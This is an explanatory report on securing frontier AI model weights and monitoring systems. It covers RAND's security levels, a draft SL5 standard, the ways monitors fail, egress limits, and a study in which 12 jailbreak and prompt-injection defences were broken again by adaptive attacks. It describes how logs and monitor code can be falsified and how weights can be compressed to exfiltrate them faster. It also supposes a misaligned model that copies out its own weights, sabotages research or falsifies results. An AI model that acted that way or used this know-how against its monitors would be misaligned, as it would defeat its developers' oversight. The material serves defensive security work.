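# Security of AI model weights and monitoring systems against adversaries who adapt

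## Model weights, monitors and adversaries who adapt

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model does its job well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so developers of the most advanced systems try to keep them on machines they control. These developers also run monitors. A monitor is any system that records or inspects what a model, a user or a machine does and can raise an alarm. The term also covers the system's logs.

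Developers thus rely on the weights staying in their possession and on the monitors reporting accurately. Criminals, intelligence services and dishonest employees may all want to steal the weights, and fooling the monitors is often a way to do it.

### What the weights are and where they sit

A language model represents text as numbers and multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, layer after layer. The result is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The model's architecture is the order and layout of these operations.

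The American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights and explained why a thief would want them more than anything else a developer owns. Building a leading model from scratch already took enormous resources. RAND cites thousands of GPU-years for OpenAI's GPT-4 (GPUs are the chips that train and run models), and reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes only computing power, which RAND put at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which the thief can perhaps infer from the structure of the weights. The copy runs without the developer's usage rules and monitors, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and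 one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

A model's architecture is harder to guard than its weights, because it is a small amount of information that many engineers need to know, and any of them can leave with it memorized. The defender's one natural advantage in protecting the weights is that they are too large to memorize, so it helps to have a definite figure for their size.

A model with one trillion parameters (its learned numbers, also called weights), each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. The sections below use this example model for all their arithmetic. Its size is realistic, since *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models of the day between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief might copy only four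 bits of each weight, because models still perform decently at that precision. A four-bit copy of the example model takes up 500 gigabytes.

A model's weights are kept in several places. During training they are spread over the memory of many chips, and the developer regularly saves copies to disk. Afterwards researchers load the finished model to study or adjust it, staff use it inside the company, and the servers that answer the public run their own copies. Some developers also install models on customers' machines. RAND treats training, research, internal use, public service and installation at a customer as five separate environments, each of which needs protection. An attacker can steal the weights through a single weak spot, such as a forgotten backup on a poorly guarded server, even if every other copy is well protected.

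### Why a computer must decrypt the weights to use them

Encryption turns data into a form that is useless without a key, which is a short secret number. It works well for weights stored on a disk or travelling between data centres. But to produce an answer, the processor has to multiply the user's input by the real values of the weights, which ordinary encryption scrambles. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that the computation therefore requires full access to the weights, the inputs and the outputs.

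In an ordinary system, a server fetches the encrypted file, decrypts it, and passes the weights from its central processor to the accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the multiplying. From then on, the weights are readable in working memory. Hardware enclaves, parts of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator, reduce this exposure, but the weights must still be decrypted for use. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes enclaves as keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only when a computation requires it.

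Homomorphic encryption, a branch of cryptography, lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The key's owner then decrypts the result to get the answer to the original calculation. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI services need. Two results from the autumn of 2026 show roughly how far it still has to go.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, passed a 128-token input through a model with 8 billion parameters in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. An earlier method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, worked with GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. They cut the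 time to generate one token from 4,715 seconds to 544, also on an H100, after first spending 4,630 seconds processing the prompt.

This is fast progress from a very slow start. Both systems also aim to protect the user's prompt rather than the model. Fan and colleagues keep the weights unencrypted on the server and state that their design does not protect them. Encrypting the weights too would take more computation, because the system would have to multiply two encrypted numbers instead of an encrypted number and a plain one. Even with unencrypted weights, crudely scaling their 366 seconds by parameter count gives nearly 13 hours for a single pass through the example model on one such chip. For now, anyone who offers a large model as a service has to decrypt its weights somewhere.

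### Monitors and how they fail

Since readable weights have to exist, developers also need to monitor activity around them. The monitors in use range from lists of who opened which file to programs that look for unusual patterns in traffic or users' queries. A simple hypothetical monitor is enough to show what can go wrong. It counts the bytes leaving the server that holds the example model, logs the total every hour, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

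A monitor may receive false or missing input. For example, a counter that measures the data leaving a server is useless, even if its count is accurate, when data can also leave over a second connection that it does not cover. To prevent this, RAND recommends that a sufficiently capable model have no separate interface through which a user can escape the monitoring.

An intruder may alter the logs, for example by changing a recorded data transfer of 2 terabytes to 2 gigabytes. RAND therefore wants logs of sensitive actions kept in a store that allows new entries but no edits to old ones.

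An intruder could also change the monitor's own program so that it omits one destination from its count. This is worse than editing the log, because the entries are already wrong when the program writes them, so inspecting the log later won't reveal any alteration. RAND proposes keeping a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of all the software that matters to the security of the weights, along with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file). Staff or automatic tools would frequently compare the running software with this copy. A mismatch can mean a break-in or a mistake, and RAND wants either one found and corrected.

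Finally, the monitor may work as intended while everybody misses the alarm. This failure often needs no adversary. It depends heavily on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. If a company's monitors check a million harmless events a day and the rate is 0.1 percent, the security team gets a thousand false alarms every day and has to find any real one among them. Raising the alarm threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more real thefts go undetected. RAND calls for combining automatic detection with manual review of samples. It also calls for adding up unusual behaviour across all of a user's sessions, and across all users in the same period, because a large theft can be split into pieces that each look innocent.

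Fixing one of these failures may not help with another. If a false count is recorded in a log that nobody can edit, it will stay there for years. Even when both the program and its log are verified, somebody still has to read the alarm.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Information security distinguishes between keeping data secret and keeping data correct. Confidentiality means that only authorised people or programs can read something. Integrity means that only authorised people or programs can change it, so that others can rely on it being what it should be. (A further property, availability, means that the thing works when someone needs it.)

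Stealing model weights breaches confidentiality. The thief copies the weights and leaves the original untouched, so the owner will probably learn of the theft from a monitor or not at all. Falsifying a log breaches integrity, because it leads the owner to believe something untrue even if the intruder took nothing. Encryption mainly protects confidentiality. It does not prevent someone from deleting an encrypted log, and it cannot show whether the numbers in the log were correct when they were recorded.

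RAND's study covers only the confidentiality of weights. It names integrity as a separate goal and notes that a developer could extend gold images from the software guarding the weights to the rest of the system. The distinction is useful, but weights and monitors each need both kinds of protection. Someone who can alter the weights can change how the model behaves, which is an integrity problem, and monitors have secrets too, such as the threshold that triggers an alarm. In practice, an attacker may well need to breach both confidentiality and integrity, copying the weights while a monitor reports falsely.

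### Threat models and Kerckhoffs's principle

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so the question can be answered only with a threat model. A threat model is a statement of what is protected, from whom, and what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do.

The encrypted Llama system described above has an unusually clear threat model. Fan and colleagues protect the prompt, and whatever the server computes from it, against a server that follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can. They do not consider a server that breaks the rules, or leaks through side effects such as patterns of memory access. They also treat the weights as public. A reader who saw only "privacy-preserving" in the title might think the system protects far more than it does. RAND's threat model covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, mostly by outsiders and insiders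 working in secret. RAND warns that a developer will have a much harder time in a country whose own intelligence services are willing to use state power against it. RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and matches each class with a security level for the defender.

The easiest part of a threat model to get wrong is what the attacker knows. An adaptive adversary knows the defence and changes the attack in response, while a static adversary keeps doing what worked last time. Few attackers seriously interested in a 2-terabyte file of model weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars would stay static for long.

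The rule for dealing with this dates from 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published two articles on military ciphers. The second of his six requirements for a good cipher was that the system should not depend on secrecy and should do no harm if it fell into enemy hands. This became known as Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system should stay secure when its design is known, as long as the key remains secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system".

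A sensible defender makes security depend on the key rather than the design, because the key is easier to replace. A design is large and many people work with it, so it gets out sooner or later, through a bribed employee, a captured machine or someone reverse-engineering the software. Replacing it may then take years. A key is small and few people need it, and if it leaks, the owner can generate another the same day.

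The principle does not oblige anyone to publish their defences. RAND accepts that developers cannot responsibly share some information about their security, and governments keep many of their ciphers secret as an extra layer of protection. Secrecy can slow an attacker down, but it is a mistake to depend on it. AI developers are poorly placed to do so because their staff move between competing companies and they use a good deal of the same software as the rest of the industry.

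Testing a defence only against old attacks does not show whether it would stop an attacker who adapts to it. If the byte counter's designers replay the traffic from a past theft in which 500 gigabytes left in one night, the alarm will sound and they can report a detection rate of 100 percent. But that thief did not know about the counter. The next one may know its limit, which connections it covers and when staff read the log. A useful test has to include an attacker who studies the counter's design and looks for a way around it.

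### Twelve defences tested a second time

The best-known measurement of the gap between the two kinds of test comes from language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took 12 published defences and attacked them again. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and several other institutions. The defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer forbids, and prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user. Some defences used careful instructions to the model, while others used extra training on known attacks, a separate filter before or after the model, or a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about.

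Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Their tests used fixed collections of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues fitted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. Most of the 12 defences then failed more than 90 percent of the time. One that had let through 2 percent of the attacks in a standard fixed set let through 96 percent of the fitted ones. The most resistant of the filters still failed in 71 percent of cases. The team also ran a public competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants together beat every challenge. On a subset where the team could compare the two, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time and the human participants, taken together, succeeded 100 percent of the time.

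One result bears directly on Kerckhoffs's principle. A defence that relies on a hidden check failed against 76 percent of attacks that used no knowledge of how it worked. When the researchers gave the attacking program full details of the published design, the figure rose to 95 percent. Secrecy lowered the failure rate by about 19 percentage points, but the defence still failed against most attacks.

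The team used different tests for different defences, following the original papers where they could, and they warn against ranking the 12 by these figures. They also tested only whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that took, and they grant that a filter which stops unsophisticated attackers has some practical value. Surviving the tests would not have proven a defence safe, since in their view an experiment can at most try hard to break a defence and fail.

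The percentages also don't estimate how often a well-guarded server would fall, because defending a language model differs from defending a network. A language model's defence has to separate harmful text from harmless text, and no one can define the boundary exactly. The defence is often itself a trained model, which makes errors. Many network defences rely on something a machine can check exactly, such as whether a signature matches a key or whether a cable is plugged in. Cryptographic definitions of security cover every possible attacker with limited computing power, so a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold. The attackers of the language models could also try repeatedly, and the automated search against the filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. An intruder in a company's network seldom gets such help and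 risks setting off an alarm with every failed attempt.

The method of testing does carry over. Nasr and colleagues take computer security as their model because attacks there are often made by hand, by experts who have studied one particular target. They complain that research on language models borrowed its habits from the older study of images altered to fool a classifier, where standard programs that needed little computing broke defences better than any person could. Their figures matter much more for monitors that are themselves trained models, such as a classifier that screens users' queries for attempts to copy the model, than for a byte counter. Assessing a byte counter requires evidence of what adaptive attackers have done to counters.

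The eight cases below include experiments, designs and real incidents, and outsiders can check some more fully than others. Three questions apply to each case: what the defenders assumed about the attacker or their own system, how an adversary who knew the defence adapted, and what the defenders did next.

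## RAND's security levels and the standard for resisting states

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Developers and journalists now use the levels as shorthand for how well a company guards its models. The levels rest mostly on expert judgement rather than measurement.

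### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND starts by sorting 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker can get closer to the weights, into nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer crime: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials such as passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy. A fifth is specific to AI and includes exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and copying a model through its public interface. The remaining four are eavesdropping and similar indirect access; physical intrusion, which ranges from secretly plugging in a device to a military takeover; tampering with suppliers; and working through people by bribery, extortion or planted job candidates.

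RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that remain secret. Many of the examples are mundane. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

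Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, fixing every flaw in a company's software doesn't make its employees harder to bribe.

### How RAND judged which attacker could do what

RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them national security officials, staff of AI companies and specialists in insider threats. The experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them the tentative scores, asked for objections, and then held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. The final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND discarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done.

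These scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, not a developer with a serious security team. They count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. A theft that requires three successive steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, has a 51 percent chance of succeeding overall. The scores also describe a single operation. An attack with a 10 percent chance of success has a 65 percent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

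When RAND (2024) announced the study, it estimated that an amateur has a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning stack, the layers of software that train and run a model. It put the most capable state's chance at more than 80 percent. The classes of attacker in between fall somewhere in that range, because RAND defines each class as having all the abilities of the ones below it. Much of the state's advantage comes from earlier investment. It already employs the researchers and maintains the tools, so one more attack requires little further spending.

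Side-channel attacks can sometimes reconstruct data from the radio signals a computer gives off or from variations in how long it takes to do its work. RAND's rule was to place a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the relevant vector. Its defences against leaked emissions start at SL4, where the weight storage must resist the simplest attempts to read those emissions. At SL5, RAND adds artificial noise and time delays. This placement suggests that the experts thought side-channel attacks were feasible for OC4 and above but not for OC1 to OC3, although RAND also adjusted its lists by hand. In all, RAND counts eight vectors that probably only the two strongest classes of attacker can use.

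The experts disagreed more about side channels than about most vectors, and more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers that a developer of advanced models has most reason to fear. RAND suspects the scores are too low, because many of the officials it interviewed said that the vast majority of top state operations never become public.

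### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

Each level has a definition, which names the attackers it should stop, and a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures that RAND and its experts think are needed to stop them. Each benchmark includes the measures from the levels below it. From SL3 upwards, the benchmarks also specify a number of independent security layers, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

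| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers attacking at random | not specified |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | not specified |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations that the most capable states put first | 8 |

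RAND's threat model first covers insiders at SL3. SL2 does not cover them, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The SL3 benchmark cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and has the rest work through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. An elite outside team, with access to the design and the code, attacks the system and also plays the part of a dishonest employee. The company sets up honeypots, which are decoys that no honest user has a reason to touch.

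An SL3 system still relies on ordinary processors and on software working as intended. This leaves it exposed to a state with many zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) and to anyone who can read the machines' emissions.

At SL4, RAND no longer accepts software or general-purpose hardware as sufficient protection where security depends on it. The developer isolates the weight storage, uses hardware to cap the rate of outgoing data and protect the monitoring logs, and uses hardware enclaves where they are available. Nobody may bring personal devices near the weight storage. The security team must be able to find zero-days itself, and management must let it put security ahead of other departments' wishes. An SL4 system remains vulnerable to a leading state that makes a single theft a top priority, and to subtler side channels. It is also vulnerable to hardware altered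 before delivery, because RAND does not require developers to make hardware in-house or buy it from an extremely reliable source until SL5.

Under SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. Staff enter only under supervision. Engineers prove mathematically that critical hardware behaves as designed, and there is no backup method for recovering a lost key. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 yet and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

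The exception for production use leaves a serious gap, because a model that answers the public must be connected to it. RAND proposes developing special hardware for such models. RAND also defines SL5 in weaker terms than the lower levels. Systems at those levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, whereas an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 benchmark would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some considered the weights insecure unless that number was in the low tens, while others called restricting access that much unnecessary or impractical.

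### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into something a company could build. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) describes the adversary as an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and with access that their state has built up over decades.

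The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the American standards agency NIST. A control is a requirement with blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for a particular use, without changing the original text. For example, one NIST control requires two people to authorise any command an organisation considers sensitive. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to operations on protected models and the keys that guard them, and require one of the two people to hold the highest grade of internal clearance. An organisation that already follows the NIST catalogue can quickly see what the draft adds.

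Version 0.1 covers 43 controls in ten families, and nearly half of them concern network protection or the supply chain. Its central design is a network with no outside connections, containing smaller isolated networks for the systems that handle the weights directly. These inner networks are called Weight Enclaves, but they are separate networks rather than the processor enclaves described earlier. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in them. A hardware cap on outgoing data is meant to work even when detection fails. Traffic between buildings passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it.

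The standard does not yet cover most of SL5 because it starts with the measures that take longest to arrange. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

Buildings that meet the draft standard take years to construct. The draft borrows from US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. It calls for continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless a safety code requires them, double interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Racks that process protected models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping radio signal by a factor of ten billion.

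Secure chips also take years to develop. An AI accelerator has to block its host computer from accessing its memory and run only signed code. Its maker must design these features into the silicon before manufacture, so a developer who asks for them after the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation.

Vetting staff is harder still, since a private company cannot run a government background investigation. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of sensitivity, with rescreening every 18 months at the lowest grade and every 13 months at the highest. Only people with the top grade may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two must always be present. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may not be enough against the adversary they describe and that the government may have to take part.

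They also acknowledge a weakness in screening material that enters the network. All outside data first goes to a separate staging area for screening, because training data and prompts can carry hidden attacks on a model, but the best available detectors are not robust against sophisticated attackers. The previous section's results on language-model defences are consistent with this.

### A model as an insider

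Thiergart and colleagues also count the model itself as a possible insider. A model that has been compromised by an attacker, or that is misaligned (meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend), might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against this overlap substantially with defences against states, and they leave measures specific to misaligned models to later versions.

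The overlap is plausible for theft, since a hardware cap on outgoing data works the same way whoever is sending it. It is less convincing for sabotage, because much of the draft's protection against insiders consists of interviews, references and employment restrictions, which can't be applied to a model. A model that writes research code every day can also do damage through that code without breaking in. The draft confines experiments that a model generates to restricted environments outside the inner networks, which limits the harm they can do but doesn't stop the model from falsifying their results.

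Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, goes further on this point. Under version 3.4, in force since July, once AI can largely automate AI research, Anthropic will keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. This monitoring will work only if the logs and the AI that searches them are trustworthy.

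### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a text carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify the report. Nobody has published the assessments, so outsiders cannot tell whether "just below" means one missing measure or many.

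In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has studied how both companies protect their systems. She told the Financial Times on the record that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this falls well short of what it takes to resist a state like China.

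Neither company disputed the rating in its published reply. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, but that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more and that companies and governments had to work on it together. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

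Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report, as Gupta relates it, that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. The remark about insiders fits the newspaper's rating fairly well, because SL3 is the level that should stop them, although Anthropic may have meant a more capable group than the disgruntled employees RAND describes. A blog commentary on the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), identifies the growing hacking ability of AI models as the main reason for the report's changes, including those to its appendix on weight security.

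Anthropic's policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry, which is above the company's own reported position. The recommendation applies to AI that can stand in for the scarce experts needed to create novel chemical or biological weapons, and to AI that can replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will not commit to following the recommendation alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped to build defences while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

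SL4, as RAND defines it, may not be enough for automated research. Anthropic wants a strong argument that attackers backed by top-tier states could not do catastrophic harm with stolen weights, but RAND's definition of SL4 covers only those states' standard operations. Thiergart and colleagues name a laboratory close to fully automated AI research as a primary use for SL5. They reason that such a laboratory's model could rapidly improve its successors, which would make stealing it a top priority for a rival state. Anthropic allows the required level to depend on the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, so it might also end up requiring SL5, but the level stated in its policy is SL4.

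### What the law requires

The law requires less than either document. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not define "adequate". Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state. This minimum set of attackers resembles the SL3 threat model. Whether a company should also defend against states depends on which other attackers it expects. Signatories must also adopt listed measures for protecting weights, or alternatives that achieve the same goals.

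In the United States, California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but it does not set a security level. NIST is writing its own overlays of SP 800-53 for AI systems, in a project now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, but says organisations are not required to use them.

Supporters of light regulation argue that companies have every reason to protect their most valuable property without being told to. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, replies that laboratories building potentially superintelligent systems still run themselves like ordinary technology firms, and that disclosure rules alone will not keep out a foreign intelligence service. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required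 to do a lot more". A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security, because it bears the commercial loss if a rival steals its model, but the public bears most of the damage if the thief uses it for a weapon.

### Resistance and compliance

RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can likely stop OC3 attackers, but in practice an assessor is likely to check whether a company has taken the measures on the SL3 list. RAND made its lists fairly specific because companies that set their own goals can reach very different ideas of what is secure. It also warns that such a list can draw attention away from an organisation's particular weaknesses, and it offers the benchmarks as guidance for security teams, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND also describes the framework in its later study of algorithmic insights (the research ideas behind a model)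 as "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

No experiment has shown that companies with every SL3 measure resist OC3 attackers while companies without them do not. The claim that each level's measures are enough to resist the corresponding attackers rests on the judgement of the 32 experts, who broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. A company may also adopt every measure but implement some of them badly.

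RAND partly addresses this problem by including test attacks in its list of security measures. SL3 includes red-teaming, in which hired experts try to break in, and SL4 adds deliberate attempts to get weights out. These tests measure resistance directly, but only against the team a company can hire, and no company hires 1,000 people for several years to test its own security. Anthropic instead asks a developer to make a strong argument that its security is sufficient, ideally for outside bodies to judge. An argument can address a company's particular weaknesses better than a checklist can, but making it persuasive is easier than making it correct. Anthropic partly concedes this when it notes that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment.

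RAND's benchmarks are public, so attackers can read them too. By Kerckhoffs's principle this should do little harm, since a lock that needs two people's keys still needs both after everyone has read about it. But RAND's list of attack vectors also gives attackers an idea of where defenders are not looking. If a developer spends its budget on the 38 listed vectors, a capable state has good reason to develop one that is not on the list. RAND assumes that unlisted vectors already exist and expects new ones.

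The main defense against unknown attacks is to add layers. If each layer stopped 90 percent of attempts, and the failures were independent, one attempt in 10,000 would get through four layers and one in 100 million would get through eight. But independence is hard to achieve. If all eight layers depend on the same administrator's account, and an attacker has a one percent chance of taking it over, the real risk is at least one percent. The SL5 draft uses two encryption devices from different manufacturers to try to make failures independent at one point in the network. Doing the same for chips is much harder because so few companies make them.

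A fixed list of measures also becomes outdated. RAND scored what was feasible in 2024 and warned that some scores could change substantially. In the same week as the Financial Times report, the American National Security Agency said that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although American officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. Every RAND level uses encryption, so if some encryption methods fail, a company could keep all its measures in place and still become less secure. RAND said from the start that the benchmarks would need corrections, but correcting them does not update ratings given under an older version.

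### What isolation costs

Rosen says that reaching a higher level would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access, and that this could slow research, though nobody has published a measurement of how much. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues shows where the delays would come from. It bans interactive coding in the networks that hold the weights, so a researcher who wants to try a small change there has to submit it for testing and signing first. It also forbids direct connections between the inner networks at different sites and requires large transfers between them to travel on encrypted drives, which might make training one model across several sites infeasible. As a speculative alternative, the draft suggests exchanging updates by drive once a day. For the example model, a full set of updates at two bytes per weight would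 be 2 terabytes, which is easy to carry, but a day is a long wait when ordinary training exchanges updates many times an hour.

The authors answer that most work can go on outside the inner networks, where researchers and models may run experimental code more freely. They also expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from research inside the company rather than from sales to customers, which would make an outside connection less important. This expectation is reasonable for a laboratory that has automated its research, but much less so for a company that makes its money by serving the same model to millions of people. RAND thinks well-designed interfaces could reduce the conflict, because most staff need to use the weights but not to copy them.

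SL5 also takes a long time to reach. Arnold points out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, facilities and vetting, so that SL5 is available to the government and industry if they need it. The Task Force likewise wants companies to prepare now and decide later. This spares them the full burden of isolation until a model justifies it, but it assumes that they will recognise that moment at least six months ahead. An adversary who has read the plan has a strong reason to steal the weights before the switch, and later security improvements cannot recover them. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Task Force's own paper, forecasts that on the default path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches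 SL5.

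## Limits on outgoing data against compressed weights

The hardware cap on outgoing data in the SL5 draft is an egress limit, which restricts how much data may leave a network or machine in a given time. It relies on the size of the weights. A page of text takes up a few kilobytes and the example model takes up 2 terabytes, so a connection that is fast enough to send customers their answers may be far too slow for stealing the weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. This holds only for data sent over the network, so an egress limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

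### How long a theft takes

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs:

time to exfiltrate = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × usable rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the copy before sending it. The usable rate is the part of the permitted outgoing traffic that the thief can fill with stolen data.

As an illustration, suppose the thief can send out 1 megabyte a second. Stealing the example model's 2 terabytes would then take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. If the thief first compresses the weights 20-fold, to 100 gigabytes, the theft would take about 28 hours. A security team that reviews its traffic records once a week would have about three chances to catch the uncompressed theft and might miss the compressed one.

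The defender knows the size of the weights and sets the total rate of outgoing data, but has to guess the compression factor, which the thief chooses.

### Greenblatt's upload limits

Ryan Greenblatt proposed an ambitious version of the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, February 2024). He wanted to cap the total data that a model's servers send out over the model's working life. If that total stayed below the size of the weights, nobody could get the weights out over the network, even with full control of the servers.

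Whether this is possible depends on how much the model writes. Greenblatt started from a rule of thumb in research on training, about 20 tokens of training text for each weight. He guessed that a developer's best model would generate at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens as it had read in training, and perhaps fewer. He reasoned that a company with more demand than that would do better to spend the money on training a better model.

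By this rule, the example model is trained on 20 trillion tokens. If it generates as many for its users, at about two bytes each, it sends out 40 terabytes, or 20 times the size of its weights. Greenblatt therefore proposed compressing the answers. An inner data centre holds the weights, and an outer one deals with the users. Both also hold a weaker model, trained to imitate the strong one, that the developer can accept losing. The inner data centre encodes each answer by arithmetic coding, which uses very few bits for words the weaker model predicts and more for surprising ones. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to recover the text. The inner data centre never needs to send users' prompts back out, and it can usually keep discarded drafts and intermediate reasoning inside.

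Greenblatt thought this might bring the average down to 0.1 bits per token, though he called himself "radically uncertain". The example model's 20 trillion tokens would then fit into 250 gigabytes, well below the 2 terabytes its weights take up.

To enforce the cap, he suggested a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and an outgoing cable that physically cannot carry data quickly and has several independent counters on it. He estimated about a 25 percent chance that such a scheme could cheaply force attackers to defeat the building's physical security, and a 60 percent chance that compressing answers and limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He also warned that he was not a security expert and that the answer depended on figures only the AI companies had.

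### Anthropic's controls

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights, among more than 100 security measures introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. The controls limit the rate of outgoing traffic, and security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic did not state the rate. It expects eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken deeply into its other systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. Anthropic also reported that the work had the side benefit of forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

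This scheme is more modest than Greenblatt's. It aims to give monitors time to catch the thief, so it depends on the monitors working and on somebody responding.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the company's limits on outgoing data experimental and describes them as a step towards networks with no outside connection, which the company might eventually need. Anthropic was not trying to stop state attackers or sophisticated insiders. It wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that the controls make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect.

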